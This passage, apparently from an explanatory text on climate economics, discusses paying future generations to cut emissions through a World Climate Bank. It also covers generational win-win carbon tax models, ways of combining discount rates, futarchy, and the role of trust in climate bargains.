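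Sunstein also described people who agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires. The members of the International Maritime Organization unanimously accepted net zero by around 2050, then split over who should pay for it. Congress can pass a law requiring "reasonable" regulation and leave an agency to decide what is reasonable. Such agreements may be necessary to get started, but they postpone the argument over what the principle requires. Lena, Omar and Ruth's agreement on a $20 tax is more useful because it is specific enough for a government to collect the tax.

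However, agreement on a result gives people little guidance about the next case. The supporters of the endangered species law will probably split over a rare beetle that contains no medicine and that no other species needs. This problem is more serious the more often the question comes up again. A legislature can adopt a $20 tax once, but it has to decide every few years whether to raise it.

### Paying ourselves to cut emissions

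People who want a tax above $20 could compensate those who don't in return for their agreement. But most of the people who would gain from a higher tax haven't been born yet, so it seems they can't pay.

In *A World Climate Bank*, Broome and Foley (2016) argue that people harmed by pollution can in effect pay the polluters to cut it, even when they can't send a payment. They imagine an island whose factories blow smog onto its neighbor. Both would gain if the neighbors paid the islanders to pollute less, but the wind is so strong that nothing can travel back against it. The islanders, however, regularly float gifts downwind. If they cut the smog and kept only a few of the gifts as their reward, both they and their neighbors would be better off.

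We are in the position of the island with the factories. We leave later generations greenhouse gases, but we also leave them roads, cities and machines. Suppose we were going to spend $120 on roads worth $360 to people in 2076. We could instead spend $100 on cutting emissions, which would prevent $500 of harm in 2076, and spend the other $20 on ourselves. People in 2076 would lose $360 of roads and avoid $500 of harm, so they would be $140 better off, and we would be $20 better off.

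Anna and Ben can both support this exchange even though Ben gives people a century from now only about a quarter of the weight Anna does. If everyone gains, it doesn't matter how much weight each generation gets. But Anna and Ben have to agree that a dollar spent on cutting emissions does more for people in 2076 than a dollar spent on roads. This is a factual claim, and it should be true for at least the first cuts. When emitting is free, people emit until the last tonne is worth almost nothing to them, so they lose almost nothing by giving it up.

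The exchange works even if people leave inheritances only by accident, because generations overlap. Today's workers could pay larger pensions to the retirees who are cutting emissions, then collect larger pensions from the next generation of workers, who will enjoy the better climate.

Broome and Foley propose that the government borrow, because it can't simply order private investors to build fewer roads. Selling bonds would raise interest rates, making some ordinary investments unprofitable. The government would spend the borrowed money on clean energy and on compensating people for the carbon price. Returning the revenue from the price wouldn't be enough to compensate them, just as the three households still lost $90 between them after receiving all the tax back.

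Taxpayers in 2076 will repay bondholders who are also alive in 2076, although people often call this borrowing from the future. As a whole, that generation gives up the roads we didn't build. Broome and Foley think some bonds would have to last about 300 years because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long, whereas long-term bonds in existing markets last about 50. They therefore propose a World Climate Bank, backed by revenue from carbon taxes or by a share of governments' other revenue.

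Broome and Foley don't think this is the best policy. They point out that even Nordhaus's calculations favor some reduction in present consumption. They recommend a policy without sacrifice because governments have spent decades refusing policies that require it. CETEx's *Adaptive fiscal policy for a hotter world* (2025) also supports borrowing for early climate investment, but on the grounds that it would leave governments with less debt in the long run than waiting would.

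### How much could every generation gain?

Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues (2021), in *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win*, modeled a world with 55 overlapping age groups and high climate damage. In their model, a carbon tax that starts at $70 a tonne and rises by 1.5% a year, combined with payments between generations, makes every generation almost 5% better off.

That model treated the world as a single region. *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* (Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, 2021) divides it into 18. The paper assumes that people care only about themselves, so the gains don't depend on anyone's generosity. In its high-damage case, the tax starts at $87.50 and rises by 1.4% a year, and climate damage in 2100 falls from about 14% of world output to about 9%. Everyone in every region and generation gains as much as if their consumption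 were 4.3% higher every year.

For everyone to gain equally, some people have to pay others very large sums:

| People | Net payment, as a share of lifetime consumption |
|---|---|
| Current and near-term generations in Russia, Eastern Europe and former Soviet Central Asia | Receive about 15% |
| Distant generations in the United States, China and Japan | Pay almost 15% |
| Distant generations in Brazil, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East | Pay about 30% |
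| Indians born after 2200 | Pay about 40% |

Indians born after 2200 pay the most because they would suffer the most from unchecked warming. They are still 4.3% better off than they would be without the policy.

The 4.3% gain isn't a forecast. The model leaves out uncertainty, and the gain would presumably be smaller if warming did less damage. If every region except China cooperated, those regions would gain about 60% less.

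### Promises that other people have to keep

People born after 2200 would pay 40% of their lifetime consumption under the plan, and they can't agree to it. The plan makes them better off only compared with a world in which we go on polluting, which weakens the reply that they don't need to consent to something that benefits them. Broome and Foley accept that the arrangement is unjust. If someone hurts you every day and you pay them to stop, you both gain, but they have still wronged you. The plan would even compensate the owners of oil and coal reserves, though only for reserves that could have earned them money. Anyone who thinks that polluters should pay has a reason to reject the plan, even if they accept every number in the model.

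Later generations might also refuse to pay. By 2200, earlier generations will already have cut emissions, and Indians will enjoy the cooler climate whether or not they repay the debt. Lenders who foresee this may not buy the bonds. Kotlikoff and colleagues therefore tested a version in which nobody's net payment exceeds 10% of lifetime consumption. Everyone still gains at least 4.0%, and Indians born in 2285 gain 35.6%. The cap is a good answer to the worry about extreme taxes, but even 10% could tempt a government to default. Broome and Foley suggest requiring members of the World Trade Organization or the International Monetary Fund to belong to the climate bank. That would help only if the other members were willing to expel a large country for leaving the climate bank.

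The present generation could also break its side of the bargain. It could borrow money meant for clean energy and spend it on tax cuts instead, which would leave its descendants with fewer roads and the same climate they would have had without the bargain.

Some people within each generation would also still lose. In the model, a person's payment depends only on their region and year of birth, so two nurses of the same age in the same country would receive the same amount even if one commuted much farther. Sallee's difficulty in identifying who loses from a gasoline tax would remain.

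It isn't obvious what it means to leave later generations no worse off. Gustaf Arrhenius, in a response to *A World Climate Bank*, objects that the same resources could leave each person with a bad life if the future population is much larger. Choosing between total resources, resources per person and some other standard requires a moral argument, which Broome and Foley had hoped to avoid. The philosopher Rob Lawlor argues that their proposal could harm both present and future people. This might happen, for example, if voters heard that no sacrifice was necessary and then rejected every policy that required one.

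### Combining discount rates

If Anna and Ben can't find a bargain that benefits everyone, they could still agree on a way to combine their values. In *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, Heal and Millner (2014) say reasonable people can disagree about the rate of pure time preference, as they can about the death penalty. They would give each person's rate equal weight, rather than have economists impose their own on everybody else.

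In their method, an imaginary planner divides society's consumption among people with different rates. The planner marks down each person's future welfare at that person's own rate, then makes the total as large as possible. A dollar in 2126 adds more to the total if Anna gets it, because she discounts it less than Ben does. The planner therefore gives Anna a growing share, and the group's rate moves towards hers. When η is 1, the group's pure time preference in year *t* is

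δ(t) = Σ δᵢwᵢe^(−δᵢt) / Σ wᵢe^(−δᵢt)

where δᵢ is each person's rate and wᵢ is their weight. With equal weights, Anna's 0.1% and Ben's 1.5% combine as follows:

| Years from now | Anna's share of consumption | Group's pure time preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80% |
| 50 | 67% | 0.56% |
| 100 | 80% | 0.38% |
| 200 | 94% | 0.18% |

This also gives Anna and Ben a reason to choose between their two ways of averaging. With an η of 1, the method values $1,000 of harm a century from now at about $156, which is the average of their amounts. Averaging their discount rates would give $125.

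But Ben could complain that equal weights don't treat him equally. He gets half of everything at the start and less than half from then on, so he would do better if they split everything equally every year. Suppose they started with equal claims on all present and future income and then traded. Ben would take most of the early income and Anna most of the later income, and together they would value the harm at only about $75. Both methods are efficient and sound fair, but equal weights lead to a tax twice as high.

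The group may also find it hard to keep to its plan. Today it expects to use a rate of 0.38% in 2126, but people who apply the method afresh in 2126 will start again at 0.80%. *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts* (Millner and Heal, 2014) compares efficient planning with voting. Planning makes everyone better off than voting does if the group can commit itself to a plan, but voting may be better if it can't. With the rates economists recommended in a survey, voting won majority support and gave the group higher welfare under a wide range of assumptions.

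### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Heal and Millner's method combines values but assumes that people agree on the forecasts. In *Futarchy*, Robin Hanson proposes a form of government that would settle the forecasts and leave values to voters. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would decide which policies would raise it.

Suppose the representatives define a welfare score, and Congress is considering a $50 carbon tax. Traders can buy two contracts that pay according to the score in 2036, one if the tax becomes law and the other if it doesn't. The exchange cancels trades in the contract whose condition isn't met and returns the money. If the first contract trades at 104 and the second at 102, traders expect the tax to raise the score by two points, so it becomes law.

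Betting markets are attractive because people lose money if they exaggerate. A steel company could tell reporters that the tax would ruin the country, but it would have to spend money betting to move the market price, and anyone who knew better could profit by betting against it. Hanson notes that racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racing experts, and that orange juice futures improve on official weather forecasts.

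But those bets pay out fairly quickly, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does harm for centuries. A contract that ends in 2036 would leave out most of the tax's benefit. The representatives could deduct points for each tonne the country emits before 2036, but to choose the number of points they would have to estimate the social cost of carbon. They would also have to decide whether a measure of national welfare should count harm abroad, such as a flood in Bangladesh.

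So nearly every dispute about discounting and standing would become a dispute about the score. That might still be an improvement, because people who dislike the tax could no longer pass off their values as forecasts about steel. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) considers 33 questions about how to design such a system, but voters would have to choose between Anna's values and Ben's under any design.

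### Dividing the gains

Suppose two countries would gain $10 billion between them from a joint carbon tax, and nothing without it. One wants to split the money equally, and the other wants $7 billion because it is poorer. Each would rather accept the other's proposal than have no deal. But even if they agree about what the tax would do, each may refuse for a while, hoping the other will give in first.

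Broome and Foley describe climate policy as "the division of a potential surplus, not the allocation of a cost," and warn that we could lose the whole surplus by failing to agree on how to divide it. Delay also shrinks the surplus. In the 18-region model, waiting 20 years reduces everyone's gain from 4.3% to 2.8%.

Even an equal percentage gain for everyone can be controversial. A gain of 4.3% is worth $2,150 a year to someone who consumes $50,000 and $215 to someone who consumes $5,000. Broome and Foley would give most of the surplus to poor people and to those who have emitted little. Kotlikoff and colleagues also calculated that if people alive today gained nothing, later generations would gain 7.7%.

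Majority voting settled the level of the tax for Lena, Omar and Ruth, but it can't settle how to divide money. Suppose they have $90 of revenue. Lena and Omar could vote to take $45 each. Ruth could then offer Omar $60 and keep $30, which both of them prefer. Lena could respond by offering Ruth an equal split that leaves Omar with nothing. Under any division, at least one person has money that the other two could vote to take, so a majority can always gain by changing it.

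### Bargains that need trust

People may also turn down a bargain because they aren't sure the other side will keep it. Suppose a family would pay $500 in carbon tax and receive a $600 dividend each year. It gains $100 if the government keeps its promise and loses $500 if it doesn't, so it should accept only if it thinks the chance of being paid is more than five in six. If it puts the chance at 75%, it expects to lose $50.

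If the family is too pessimistic in giving the dividend a 75% chance of surviving, better evidence could persuade it to accept the tax. But if the government agrees that a later Congress has a one in four chance of canceling the dividend, they share a model, so better evidence won't resolve the disagreement. The family is then right to refuse until the promise is more reliable.

Mistrust can also spoil a compromise. If Anna and Ben agree to average their two figures, Ben could lower the result from $156 to about $125 by claiming that he would pay nothing. Anna could then raise it to $249 by doubling her figure. Each has a reason to exaggerate, and a stronger one if they suspect the other is doing it. Majority voting has an advantage here because Ruth gains nothing by asking for $2,000.

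Taylor and Bosworth recognize that impartial people may fail to agree if they suspect that others are fanatics, or even that others suspect them of being fanatics. They think that giving reasons everyone could accept can partly replace the missing trust. For example, Ben can examine Anna's argument about headaches in 2126 whether or not he trusts her. But no argument made today can guarantee a promise to pay a dividend in ten years.

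The government could pay the dividend before it collects the tax. The family would then risk much less, but the government would have to trust the family not to take the money and then vote for a party that promises to abolish the tax.
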